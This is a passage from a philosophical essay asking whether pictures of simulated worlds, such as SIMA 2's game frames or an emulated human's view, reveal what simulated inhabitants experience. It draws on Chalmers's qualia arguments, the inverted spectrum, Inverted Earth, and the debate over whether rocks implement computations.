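Finally, Minnick and colleagues recorded the fly's leg commands during successful runs, turned the fly by 30 degrees, and played the commands back to its body, ignoring the network's output. The replayed flies reached 2 per cent of the sources, while flies with working senses reached 94 per cent from the same starting position. If the researchers hadn't turned the fly, it would presumably have walked around each wall much as it did in the original run, even though nothing it sensed had any effect. So a film of one successful walk can't show that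 the fly was using its senses. The researchers had to change the situation and see whether the fly adjusted.

### Agents that receive the player's screen

A rendered picture is the most reliable guide to an agent's input when the agent receives the same frames as a person. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays video games such as *No Man's Sky* with a simulated keyboard and mouse. It receives 720p colour frames, written instructions and a record of its own earlier reasoning, but no hidden information about the game's state. A 720p frame normally has 1,280 × 720 pixels with three values each, or about 2.8 million numbers.

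The agent SIMA 2 and a person watching the same game don't receive quite the same input. SIMA 2 takes the latest frame from time to time and misses the ones in between. Its interface includes vision but not sound, so a human player would hear a recorded scream but SIMA 2 would not. SIMA 2 also plays the game from outside, like a person at a keyboard. In games that show the hero from behind, both the player and SIMA 2 see the back of the hero's head, which the hero couldn't see even if it had working eyes.

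For colour, though, this is as close as a viewer can get to the agent's input. If the leaf on the screen is (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), the same three numbers enter the agent's network. That does not guarantee that the picture shows how the leaf appears to the agent, if anything appears to it at all.

### The same pixels with red and green exchanged

Simple algebra shows that even if a simulated creature receives the same pixels as a human viewer, the rendered view may not reveal how the world appears to the creature. This argument, which is not from the SIMA Team, applies to many neural networks that process images.

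The first layer of such a network typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Let $x$ be the red, green and blue values of a pixel and $W$ the matrix, so that the layer computes $Wx$. Let $P$ be the operation that exchanges the red and green values. We now make two changes. We apply $P$ to every frame before it goes to the screen and to the agent, and we replace the weights $W$ with $WP^{-1}$. The first layer then computes

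$$(WP^{-1})(Px) = W(P^{-1}P)x = Wx.$$

This is what it computed before. Everything after the first layer receives the same numbers and does the same things with them. For example, suppose one unit in the first layer has the weights −1 for red, 2 for green and 0.5 for blue:

| | Pixel ($R, G, B$) | Weights | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, original frames | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | −1, 2, 0.5 | 1.2 |
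| Leaf, exchanged frames | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 2, −1, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Berry, original frames | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | −1, 2, 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Berry, exchanged frames | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 2, −1, 0.5 | −0.3 |

After the leaf and berry colours are swapped on the screen, a viewer sees red leaves and green berries. The agent presses the same keys as before, so the game continues in the same way. If the agent used to type "green leaf", it still does, although the leaf on the screen is now red.

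The viewer and the agent share every pixel both before and after the exchange. Suppose the agent has experiences and they depend on what happens after the first layer. Then its experience of the leaf stays the same, while the viewer's changes from green to red. The two experiences can't match both times, and we can't tell from the shared pixels whether they match before the exchange, after it or never.

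Someone could object that the network isn't quite the same after the exchange, because its first layer has different inputs and weights. Perhaps experience depends on those too. But we would need a reason to think that a large number in the first position feels red. "R" is only a name that programmers give to that position, and some image software stores blue first. Programmers who move a network from one kind of software to the other sometimes rearrange its first-layer weights in just this way, and nobody supposes that they have changed how anything looks to it. (The case resembles the inverted spectrum puzzle.)

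The argument works only if we make both changes. If we swapped the colours but kept the weights the same, the network would process the leaf as it used to process the berry, and the agent might try to eat it. So the numbers in the frames affect what the network does, but their effect depends on the weights, which a viewer can't see on the screen.

We can use the same algebra for shape. Let $P$ rearrange the 1,024 pixels from each of flybody's eyes instead of the colours. With matching weights, the network would compute what it computed before, while a viewer of the rearranged frames would see only a jumble of grey squares. Image-processing networks usually apply the same small set of weights across the picture. A rearranged first layer could no longer do this, but it could perform the same calculation with a larger matrix. So even the outlines in a shared picture don't have to look to a creature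 the way they look to us.

Both rearrangements keep different frames different, so if the leaf and the berry differ on the screen, the viewer can correctly conclude that the agent's input differs too. The rest of the network may still lose that difference, as with the fly whose responses to two odours are nearly identical.

### Two meanings of "rendering"

The word "rendering" can mean drawing for viewers, as it has so far, or generating what a creature perceives when the creature needs it. This ambiguity is partly why people are tempted to treat a picture as a creature's view. Vaxenburg and colleagues use the word for both the sharp picture intended for readers and the blurry images sent to the fly's controller. Park and colleagues use it for turning the entry for a stove into a sentence for a character, which involves no picture.

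*The Elegant Simulation* (2026), a philosophical essay that has not been peer reviewed, is about the second kind. It responds to critics, including Godfrey-Smith, who doubt that anyone could have enough computing power to simulate a whole world in full detail. The essay proposes that a simulated world could leave most things unspecified until an inhabitant interacts with them. For example, the inside of a stone could remain undetermined until somebody looked. The essay compares this to video games, which save computation by showing fine detail only where a player might notice it.

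To write this down, let $q_t$ stand for what the inhabitants are examining at step $t$, and let $G$ be the program that fills in the missing details. Then

$$s_{t+1} = F(G(s_t, q_t)).$$

$G$ helps update the simulated world's state, unlike ordinary rendering, which only draws the world for viewers. If we switched $G$ off, a creature that broke open a stone would find nothing inside.

A world like this would cause a new problem for outside viewers, which the essay doesn't discuss. A viewer could point a camera at the inside of a stone before any inhabitant had opened it. If the program made up an interior just for the picture, the inhabitants might later find something else there. If it saved that interior as part of the world's state, the viewer would have changed the world by looking. A picture of something an inhabitant is examining would be safer, because the program must already have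 generated what is there.

The essay also uses "rendering" for perception itself. It describes conscious beings as "nodes of instantiation", the places where a hidden background becomes a perceived world. It counts a bee's response to ultraviolet as rendering, and also a person's perception of electromagnetic waves as colours. Its first evidence is that each kind of animal perceives only the part of the world that its senses can detect. It adds analogies with computer networks, which it acknowledges are limited. If we accept this usage, an inhabitant perceives a rendered world by definition. This doesn't imply that it perceives what is on our monitor, because a picture for viewers is a rendering only in the other sense.

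The two kinds of rendering can coincide. Genie 3, a program from Google DeepMind, starts from a written description or an image and generates a world as someone explores it with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds of this kind. The update rule is usually separate from the drawing program, but programs like Genie 3 predict what comes next from current observations and the explorer's actions, so the picture helps to determine what happens next. When SIMA 2 walks through a generated forest, it receives the frames that a person would see, and there may be no underlying leaf whose colour differs from the one in the picture.

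The first two steps of the inference then hold almost automatically for the leaf's colour on the screen. But someone could swap red and green in Genie 3's output before it reaches both the screen and SIMA 2, and adjust SIMA 2's first layer to compensate. SIMA 2 would take the same walk, but the person watching would see it pass through a forest with red leaves.

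## When a picture could match what an inhabitant sees

A viewer can't tell from the screen whether an agent processes red the way the viewer processes green, because the screen doesn't show the agent's weights. This doubt is weakest for an emulated human. An emulation simulates a particular person's brain in enough detail to keep its functional organisation, so it should process signals from its eyes as that person's brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but if a picture can match what any inhabitant sees, it should match what an emulated human sees.

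### Nora and her copy

Suppose someone scans the eyes and brain of a woman called Nora and runs an emulated copy of them in a simulated forest. The simulation models light in full, and the copy's eyes respond to it. While the copy looks at a leaf, a program takes a picture from the position of the copy's eye, and Nora looks at this picture on a monitor.

The monitor only needs to show Nora a metamer of the leaf's light. Let $s$ be the spectrum that reaches the copy's eye and $A$ the matrix of sensitivities of Nora's three kinds of cone, which the copy shares. The copy's cone responses are $As$. Let the columns of $D$ be the spectra of the monitor's red, green and blue lights, and let $w$ hold the amounts of each. Nora's responses to the monitor are $ADw$, and they equal the copy's if

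$$w = (AD)^{-1}As.$$

The monitor can show this colour if none of the three amounts is negative or above its maximum. Ordinary renderers use the standard observer instead of $A$, so they would match the copy's responses only approximately.

An example with only two kinds of cone shows why Nora is a better viewer than a stranger. Suppose light comes in three bands and the leaf sends 2, 6 and 2 units to the copy's eye. The first kind of cone responds with half of the first band plus all of the second, which is 7. The second kind responds with half of the second band plus all of the third, which is 5. A monitor that emits only the first and third bands can produce the same responses in Nora by sending 14 units of the first and 5 of the third. Suppose a stranger's first kind of cone responds to 0.6 of the first band instead of 0.5. Its response to the monitor is 8.4, a fifth more than the copy's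 7. Its response to the leaf's own light would be 7.2, so most of the error arises because the monitor emits a different mix of light from the leaf.

The large disagreement over pure green among people with normal colour vision is partly a difference of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person.

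The table lists what a match requires. The list is a reconstruction, since philosophers have discussed some of these conditions but have not applied them to pictures of simulated worlds.

| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The simulated world contains light, or the eye and the picture use the same invented spectra | The picture shows an artist's colour label, and the eye receives something else or nothing |
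| The inhabitant's cones have the same sensitivities as the viewer's | Surfaces that match for one may differ for the other |
| The picture comes from the eye's position at the same moment and fills the same angle | The viewer sees things hidden from the inhabitant, or sees the leaf at a different apparent size |
| The viewer looks at the same point in the scene | The leaf falls on a different part of the retina |
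| The display can produce the required colours at the required brightness | Clipping changes vivid colours, and sunlight turns into the glow of a monitor |
| The viewer's eyes have adapted to the same light, with nothing else in view | The same cone signals can lead to a different apparent colour |
| The inhabitant's brain processes the signals as the viewer's does | Red and green could change places, as in the agent with exchanged weights |
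| Functional organisation fixes experience | The copy could see other colours, or nothing |

Engineers could come closer to meeting most of these conditions with a headset that follows the copy's gaze and gives Nora a separate picture for each eye, but no display can help with the last one.

### What the copy shares with Nora

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines functional organisation as an abstract pattern of causes. We specify it by giving the number of components in a system, the possible states of each, how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the system's inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states. We don't specify what the components are made of. The description must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably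 sufficient.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. He requires corresponding states because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as his isomorph.

Nora and her copy aren't isomorphs, so the principle doesn't apply to them directly. Nora is sitting in an office and knows that she is looking at a monitor, while her copy is standing in a simulated forest. Their cones respond alike, but much of the rest of their brains is in different states. To use the principle, we need an intermediate case in which Nora stands in a real forest with her brain in the same state as her copy's. If the principle is true, she and her copy then have identical experiences. The remaining difference is between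 seeing a real forest and seeing a picture of one, and it would exist even if there were no simulations.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's fading-qualia argument starts by assuming that the principle is false in the most extreme way, so that a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, experiences nothing. We can then imagine a series of systems between Chalmers and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one of Chalmers's neurons and receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same, so every system says and does the same things.

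Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, at the other end of the series, experiences nothing of the game. If experience disappears all at once somewhere in between, we could turn the whole rich experience on and off by swapping a single neuron for its chip and back. Chalmers thinks this would be a sudden jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

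The alternative is that experience fades. Joe, who is halfway between Chalmers and Robot, perhaps sees faint pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe still praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgement is a matter of brain function, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is then awake, sensible and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the view that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

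The philosopher John Searle described a different outcome, in which the patient goes blind, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could form this horrified thought. His remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips are having the thought.

An emulation on an ordinary computer has no separate chip for each neuron, so the argument needs a further stage to reach Nora's copy. Chalmers imagines tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records of each component's state, until one of them does all the work. A processor that updates one stored neuron after another is in roughly that position. Chalmers thinks the system as a whole would still be conscious if the causal organisation survived among the records. (Some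 philosophers deny that any simulation could be conscious, whatever its organisation.)

Critics question whether Joe's mistake is as hard to believe as Chalmers says. Schwitzgebel points out in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self* (2010) that people can be wrong about how rich their experience is. Some blind patients even deny that they are blind, though Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Ned Block objects, as Mogensen reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which sounds like an impairment. Calling Joe healthy because he functions like Chalmers assumes that only functioning matters.

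Mogensen himself replies that there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious. He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it bit by bit with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is clearly not a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, it may be unclear whether Joe, half neurons and half chips, still has the original vivid experience, but he clearly doesn't have a faded one. So nobody in the series is definitely conscious and wrong about what their experience is like.

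This reply has a problem if the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. Joe should then definitely hear the game but see nothing, and fail to notice that he sees nothing. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern across the whole brain. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) calls this the greatest weakness of his response. His reply also requires that borderline cases of consciousness exist. Chalmers and many others find this hard to believe, though it is easier to accept given that people evolved gradually from single cells.

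### Violets and marigolds

Chalmers accepts that even if his fading-qualia argument succeeds, the copy could still see the leaf as red. If experience shifted gradually from red to blue along the series, the people in the middle would see all the distinctions they claimed to see, in colours as vivid as they claimed, so nobody would be badly wrong about their own experience.

John Locke described the inverted spectrum in 1689. He supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea of color that a marigold produces in another's, because their sense organs differ, and that neither man could find out. Locke thought people's ideas were in fact mostly alike, but didn't say why. His near-contemporary Nicolas Malebranche thought few people had exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

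Locke's men would be easier to detect than he supposed, because human colours aren't symmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone with the two exchanged would say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and the rest of us would notice. Yellow also turns brown when darkened, while blue still looks blue. Exchanging red and green avoids the problem with light yellows, but people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. Sydney Shoemaker replied that the inversion only has to work for some possible creature, such as one that sees in shades of grey. Block likewise suggested people much like us whose colours lack these asymmetries.

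Shoemaker also argued that if a detectable inversion is possible, an undetectable one should be too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, a man wakes up one morning to find that glowing coals look blue and the sky looks red. He learns to call the coals "red" again, though he remembers how they used to look. Then he loses the memory and behaves like everyone else. If this can happen to him in middle age, somebody else could be inverted from birth. Daniel Dennett and others doubt the step with the lost memory, because the man then has no sense that anything is wrong, and his experience may no longer be inverted.

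None of this yet threatens the match between Nora and her copy, because functionalists can reply that people who behave alike but see different colours must differ in how their brains produce the behaviour. Nora's copy shares her functional organisation as well as her behaviour, so the objection needs an inversion between people with the same functional organisation. Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that such an inversion is possible, because the idea makes sense. But an idea can make sense and still describe something impossible. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that gold has atomic number 79, for example, yet on a common view gold couldn't have had any other.

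### A switch between red and blue

Chalmers designed his dancing-qualia argument to rule out inversion between isomorphs. He begins by assuming that he sees a red apple as red and his silicon isomorph sees it as blue.

1. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into the isomorph in ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences.
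2. These two systems differ only in a circuit that makes up a tenth of the brain or less. It consists of neurons in one and chips in the other. To simplify, suppose that the first sees red and the second sees blue.
3. Surgeons install a copy of the silicon circuit in the first system's head, as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
4. When someone flips the switch, the first system becomes practically the same as the second, so it now sees blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the apple alternate between red and blue.
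5. The two circuits do the same job, so everything else in the brain goes on as if nobody had touched the switch. The person doesn't start, exclaim or judge that anything has changed.

Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person could stare at an apple while it turned from red to blue and not notice. He adds that if a circuit's material could affect colour in this way, our own experiences might be changing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons keep changing and evolution would select only for what they do.

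The switch also helps with an old doubt about whether Nora's experience can be compared with her copy's. Some philosophers hold that it makes no sense to ask whether one person's red is like another's, although one person can compare colours seen at different times. Chalmers makes the comparison within one person. Surgeons could in principle implant a chip in Nora's head that did the work of the copy's visual cortex, and the question would then be whether her own red had changed.

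van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, deny that it is within one. They agree that a person who failed to notice dancing colours would be very strange, but they don't think the colours dance for anybody. They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the person with the silicon one SiliBob. When the switch flips, reports stop coming from one system and start coming from the other. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue. The experience has changed, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences a change. To notice one, SiliBob would have to recall how the apple looked before, and if he uses the silicon cortex to recall colours, the remembered apple may be blue as well.

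Chalmers partly anticipated this. He admits that swapping half a brain might create a new person, who would have nothing to notice, so he limits the swap to a tenth, which most of us would expect to survive if the replacement were good. But van Heuveln and colleagues ask whether the newly connected system experiences a change, and limiting the size of the swap doesn't answer that. Their argument doesn't rely on there being two persons, a question they consider impossible to settle fairly.

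Schwitzgebel points to change blindness, people's tendency to miss large changes in what they are looking at. This is weaker evidence, because people usually see the change once they know where to look, whereas Chalmers's subject would miss it however carefully he watched the apple. Perhaps more telling, Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading-qualia argument stronger than the dancing-qualia argument, which is the one that the match in colour between Nora and her copy depends on.

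If both arguments are sound, they establish a law of nature about isomorphs, not a logical truth. Chalmers allows that a world with different laws might contain an unconscious copy of Nora. The arguments also don't establish which experience goes with which organisation. We can use them to infer what Nora's copy experiences only because Nora knows what red looks like to her. A creature that a programmer invented isn't a copy of anyone, so we can't use Chalmers's principle to work out how a leaf looks to it. And if a chip can't do everything a neuron does, as some philosophers suspect, silicon isomorphs of people may be impossible, in which case the principle would never apply to one.

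Chalmers also lists a few gaps in his argument. It allows inversions too slight to notice and inversions at the edge of attention. It also doesn't cover systems that run at different speeds or have different pasts, since a slow circuit won't work in a fast brain and switching circuits can't change anyone's history. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed or history to affect the colours a system experiences, but an emulation is likely to differ from its original in both. It might take a day of our time to live through one second of its own, and everything it has seen since the scan has been simulated.

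### A traveller on Inverted Earth

Some philosophers believe that experience depends on a person's surroundings and sometimes on the past. Pautz explains this view, which Fred Dretske and Michael Tye have defended, in *How Does Color Experience Represent the World?* A thermometer represents a temperature because that temperature normally causes its reading. In the same way, a brain state represents a colour because things of that colour normally cause it. Colours are types of reflectance, and to experience green is to represent one of those types. On this view, which Tye sums up as "phenomenal character is in the world", the brain's activity alone doesn't determine what an experience is like.

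Dretske and Tye developed their view for other purposes, but it can be applied to Nora and her copy. When Nora looks at the monitor, there is no leaf in front of her, but her brain is in a state that green leaves normally cause, so she experiences green, as she would if she hallucinated a leaf. The corresponding state in her copy normally results from a simulated reflectance, which is a set of stored numbers and reflects no light. If simulated and real reflectance are different properties, Nora and her copy have different experiences, even if all their cones and neurons correspond. A defender of the view could say that both brains represent an abstract property that real and simulated leaves share. The two experiences would then match, but colours would no longer be ways of reflecting light.

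Block's thought experiment in *Inverted Earth* (1990) tests views of this kind. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The sky is yellow and grass is red, and people there use "blue" to mean yellow. Scientists put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. The lenses cancel the difference, so the sky looks as it always did. Block argues that after perhaps fifty years among the locals, you mean yellow by "blue", as they do, and your beliefs about the sky's colour are correct. Yellow things now normally cause the brain state that blue things used to cause. If your experience is whatever that state represents, the sky should by now look yellow to you, but Block thinks it looks the same as on the day you arrived.

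Nora's copy is a traveller of this sort. Real leaves caused the green experiences it remembers from before the scan, whether those were its own or only Nora's, and simulated leaves cause the ones it has now. It doesn't need lenses, because the simulation already gives its eyes the right input. If Block is right, the copy's experience of green stays the same and Nora's picture continues to match it. If experience depends on what normally causes it, the picture may match on the first morning but no longer match some years later. The copy wouldn't notice the change, and no test on its brain would reveal it.

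Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view, but its defenders have replies. In a thesis on theories of this kind, Macpherson examines one that appeals to biological purpose. On this theory, if evolution gave our visual states the function of detecting certain reflectances, they keep that function when we move to another planet. The copy might then see the colours Nora sees, provided that it inherits the purposes of her brain as well as its structure. A person whom programmers designed from scratch would not inherit those purposes, even with a brain exactly like the copy's. The two could stand side by side in the forest with identical neural activity and see different colours, or only one of them might see any.

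In a later article, Macpherson argues that Inverted Earth is a more serious problem than people had thought for those who also believe that surroundings determine what our beliefs are about. If the biological reply is right, the traveller's words and beliefs would come to fit the yellow sky while her experience still presented it as blue. *Inverted Earth (2009)*, a university handout, answers that this isn't a radical break with the usual theory of belief, which says only that some beliefs depend on surroundings.

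Pautz uses neuroscience to argue against the tracking view. Blue looks more like purple than like green. But in Pautz's example of a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf, the ball's reflectance is, if anything, closer to the leaf's than to the grape's. Studies found a better match in V4, an area of the visual cortex, where colours that look alike go with similar patterns of activity. Pautz then imagines twins whose brains respond to the same reflectances but with different patterns of activity. In one twin, the pattern for the ball is closer to the pattern for the leaf, and he sorts the ball with the leaf. It is reasonable to think that the ball looks greenish to him and blue to his brother, although both brains track the same property.

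This gives limited support to the match between Nora and her copy, because the emulation preserves the similarities among patterns in V4. The measurements come from living brains, so they can't show whether the brain's organisation or its biology is what matters. They are evidence against the idea that the leaf alone determines how it looks, but they are compatible with the view that only neurons can produce an experience of green.

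### Attention, expectation and feeling

Suppose all these objections fail, and the copy in its forest has exactly the experience Nora would have in a real forest. Nora would still have to work out what that experience is like from what she sees on the monitor.

A picture can be sharp from edge to edge, but people see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze (Frankish 2025, *Consciousness is not what it seems*). If you stare at one point while someone holds up objects off to the side, you will struggle to identify them or their colours. The whole scene seems detailed because our eyes keep moving and pick up detail wherever they land. The copy's eyes move according to its interests and Nora's according to hers, so within a second she may have noticed a bird that the copy missed.

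Even if a headset made Nora's gaze follow the copy's, she might not be paying attention to the same things. The copy could be looking straight at the leaf while listening for footsteps, and might miss a change in the leaf that Nora would see at once. Nora couldn't tell from the picture that the copy had missed it.

The copy also has expectations. If it has picked berries from a certain bush every morning, it may recognise a red blur at the edge of its view as a berry, while Nora sees only the blur. It also expects the branch in front of it to scratch if it walks on, whereas Nora knows that the branch on her monitor is a picture and can't scratch her.

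Chalmers's basketball fan had a headache and could smell junk food while he looked at the uniforms. A picture of the uniforms would have left out both, and a picture of what the copy sees would leave out its cold hands and hunger. Some of this may affect how things look. If the berries once made the copy ill, they might look disgusting to it in the same red that Nora finds pretty. If the parts of an experience depend on the whole, as Mogensen's reply to Chalmers needed to assume, we can't simply take the red out of the copy's experience and compare it with Nora's. It is then doubtful that the two share the red and differ only in the disgust.

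The people running the simulation could bring Nora's experience closer to the copy's by giving her the forest's sounds, its cold air and the copy's diary. Chalmers's principle would apply to her directly only if her brain were in the same state as the copy's, and she would then believe she was standing in the forest.

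## Whether simulated perception involves any experience

Nora's picture can match what her copy sees only if the copy sees anything. A screen makes it easy to assume that it does, because a computer that looks like a box giving off heat without a monitor seems to have creatures in it when a monitor shows a forest.

### Removing the screen

*Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a hypothetical computer that simulates a conscious brain and shows it on a screen in real time. If we remove the screen, the brain should stay conscious, because the screen is there only for the observer. If we also remove the graphics card, the brain should still be conscious, because the card prepares the images but plays no part in simulating the brain.

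Switching off the rendering doesn't alter the simulated world's states or how they change, because the update rule, $F$, doesn't use the rendered images. If an inhabitant's experience depends only on those states and how they change, switching off the rendering can't affect it.

The graphics card that draws the viewer's picture may also draw the camera images that a creature such as Vaxenburg and colleagues' fly receives. Removing the card would then blind the creature, so the argument applies only to drawing that nothing in the simulation uses.

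The argument also assumes that the brain was conscious to begin with. Someone who doubts this can use the same reasoning to reply that if the pictures contribute nothing to a creature's experience, better pictures don't make experience more likely. A game character with a few hit points, for example, would get no closer to seeing if an artist redrew it in high resolution.

### A pile of sand

The post's author removes parts until nobody can extract any information about the brain from the computer. The author thinks the brain should still be conscious, because experience can't depend on whether an outsider can make sense of the computation. But then it is hard to say what makes something a simulation of a brain.

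The author imagines blowing on a pile of sand from different angles and at different speeds. Each blow is an input, and the resulting arrangement of grains is an output. With enough patience, someone could compile a table that pairs every mental state of a conscious brain with a state of the pile. If this table made the pile a simulation of a conscious brain, then wind that blew on the sand exactly as the person would have would also run the simulation. The author finds this absurd, since by the same method we could call any sufficiently complex object a simulation of you.

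The author concludes that experience can't occur in simulations. On this view, a simulation helps an observer to understand some other system, much as an analogy does, but doesn't create that system. If someone changes the program so that the simulated person suffers, nobody suffers, and the program just stops predicting the original correctly. (The author uses "rendering" for the whole process of simulating. That fits the view, on which running $F$ is only another way to depict something.)

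The screen and graphics card carry information out of the simulation. A computer without them, in a sealed room, still applies $F$ at every step. Reducing it to a pile of sand means also removing the parts that apply $F$. The author mentions two other possible conclusions: that every mind a computer could simulate exists, or that experience occurs in some simulations but not others. The second requires a test that a computer passes and a pile of sand fails.

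### What the sand would have done

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the worry about sand long before the post. Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. Putnam offered a proof, which Chalmers sets out and tries to answer in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

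Putnam's proof concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules that determine which state comes next. One such machine alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because the radiation that reaches it keeps changing. If A stands for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for those in the other three, then the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any sequence of states, including one that describes a creature in a forest.

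Chalmers replies that the rock has only matched a trace, the states the machine goes through on one occasion. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go to B whenever it was in A, even if conditions around it had been slightly different. The machine's rules that didn't come up between 12:00 and 12:07 would have to hold too.

To see the difference, suppose the creature in the grid room walks east through six cells. Someone photographs a pile of sand after each of six gusts of wind, then writes a table that pairs each photograph with the corresponding cell, in order.

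| | Grid program | Pile of sand |
|---|---|---|
| The actual walk | The creature goes from cell 1 to cell 6 | The sand forms the six patterns in the table |
| If a wall had stood in cell 4 | The creature stops in cell 3 | Nothing in the sand corresponds to a wall, so the same patterns form |
| If the wind had been stronger | The creature goes from cell 1 to cell 6 | The sand forms patterns that aren't in the table |

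Chalmers admits that a rock can meet his first set of conditions more easily than one might think. Under these conditions, an object implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a reliable clock and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. The clock goes through a dependable sequence of states, and the dial's other positions provide sequences for the automaton's rules that weren't used in the actual run. Many rocks would qualify, since a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

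Automata that respond to inputs are harder for an object to implement. But an object with a dial and a record of all its past inputs implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as the object. If minds depended on automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata, whose states have no parts. He proposes machines whose state is a list, $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, and requires each item to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must be able to vary independently, and each must change as the rules prescribe for every combination of states. This is hard to satisfy because even a creature with 100 parts, each with two possible values, has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible states. At 1,000 steps a second, it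 passes through at most 60,000 of them in a minute, but the physical system must also be set up to change correctly from all the others.

A real pile of sand is not a working computer. It would be one if it were organized so that a person's blowing controlled it in the right way. The claim that it could run a mind would then be much less absurd, whether the air came from a person or the wind.

One can still ask why experience should depend on things that don't happen. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking an idle connection in a system doesn't change what the system does, but it changes some facts about what the system would have done. Maudlin thinks it implausible that this could alter or remove an experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) also argues against Chalmers, using a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every ordinary open system matches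 the trace of an automaton running a program for a limited time. If a trace is enough for experience, then rocks have experiences; otherwise, an idle connection can determine whether a system sees a leaf or sees nothing. Chalmers grants that Maudlin's argument needs a longer answer than he gives.

Chalmers doesn't discuss how the distinction between a trace and an implementation affects what a viewer can learn from the picture. Suppose the computer saves every state of the forest and later plays the states back. The film on the monitor is the same both times. The original run may meet Chalmers's conditions, but the playback doesn't, because a wall placed in the creature's path wouldn't change what happens. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life wouldn't be a cognitive system. So even if the right computation is enough for experience, the picture doesn't reveal whether that computation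 is running. To find out, someone has to interfere with the simulation or examine how the program works. If the computation is running and the inhabitant is a copy of someone like Nora, the picture can be informative in the way it was for her.

### Ice cubes and goggles

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denies that computing is enough for a mind, though he accepts that computers compute and rocks mostly don't. In *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality*, he defines computation as the manipulation of symbols according to their shapes, regardless of their meaning, and a simulation as a computation that people can systematically interpret as the properties of real things.

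His example is a melting ice cube. A computer can send the simulation's output to goggles and gloves, and the wearer will seem to see and feel ice melting. But the computer contains no ice, only symbols that we can interpret as ice. If one stored number falls from 10 to 9 while another rises from 0 to 1, we might interpret this as ice turning into water or as money moving between two bank accounts. The numbers look like ice because the goggles turn them into light for a person with real eyes.

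In *Appearance and Reality*, a response to an interview with Chalmers, Harnad considers simulating the goggles, the gloves and the wearer too. He says the result would no longer be virtual reality, only more simulation. The numbers for the ice would affect the numbers for the goggles, and those would affect the numbers for an eye, but nobody would see anything. On this view, a human user sees ice that isn't there, but a simulated world has no inhabitants to see it. Harnad regards the idea that we might be simulated as incoherent.

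Everybody agrees that simulated ice isn't cold, but a computer that simulates a sum does get the answer. The dispute is about whether seeing is more like being cold or doing a sum. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) uses Searle's Chinese room argument to argue that seeing is like being cold. Searle imagines memorising a program that answers questions in Chinese. He can follow its rules perfectly and still report that he doesn't understand a word. Since he is running the program himself, he concludes that running it isn't enough for understanding.

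A common reply is that the program in Searle's head produces a second mind that understands Chinese, although Searle doesn't. Harnad complains that this repeats the claim in dispute. He is right that the reply contains no evidence for a second mind, but Searle's report that he doesn't understand Chinese isn't strong evidence against one either, because he wouldn't expect to be aware of another mind's thoughts.

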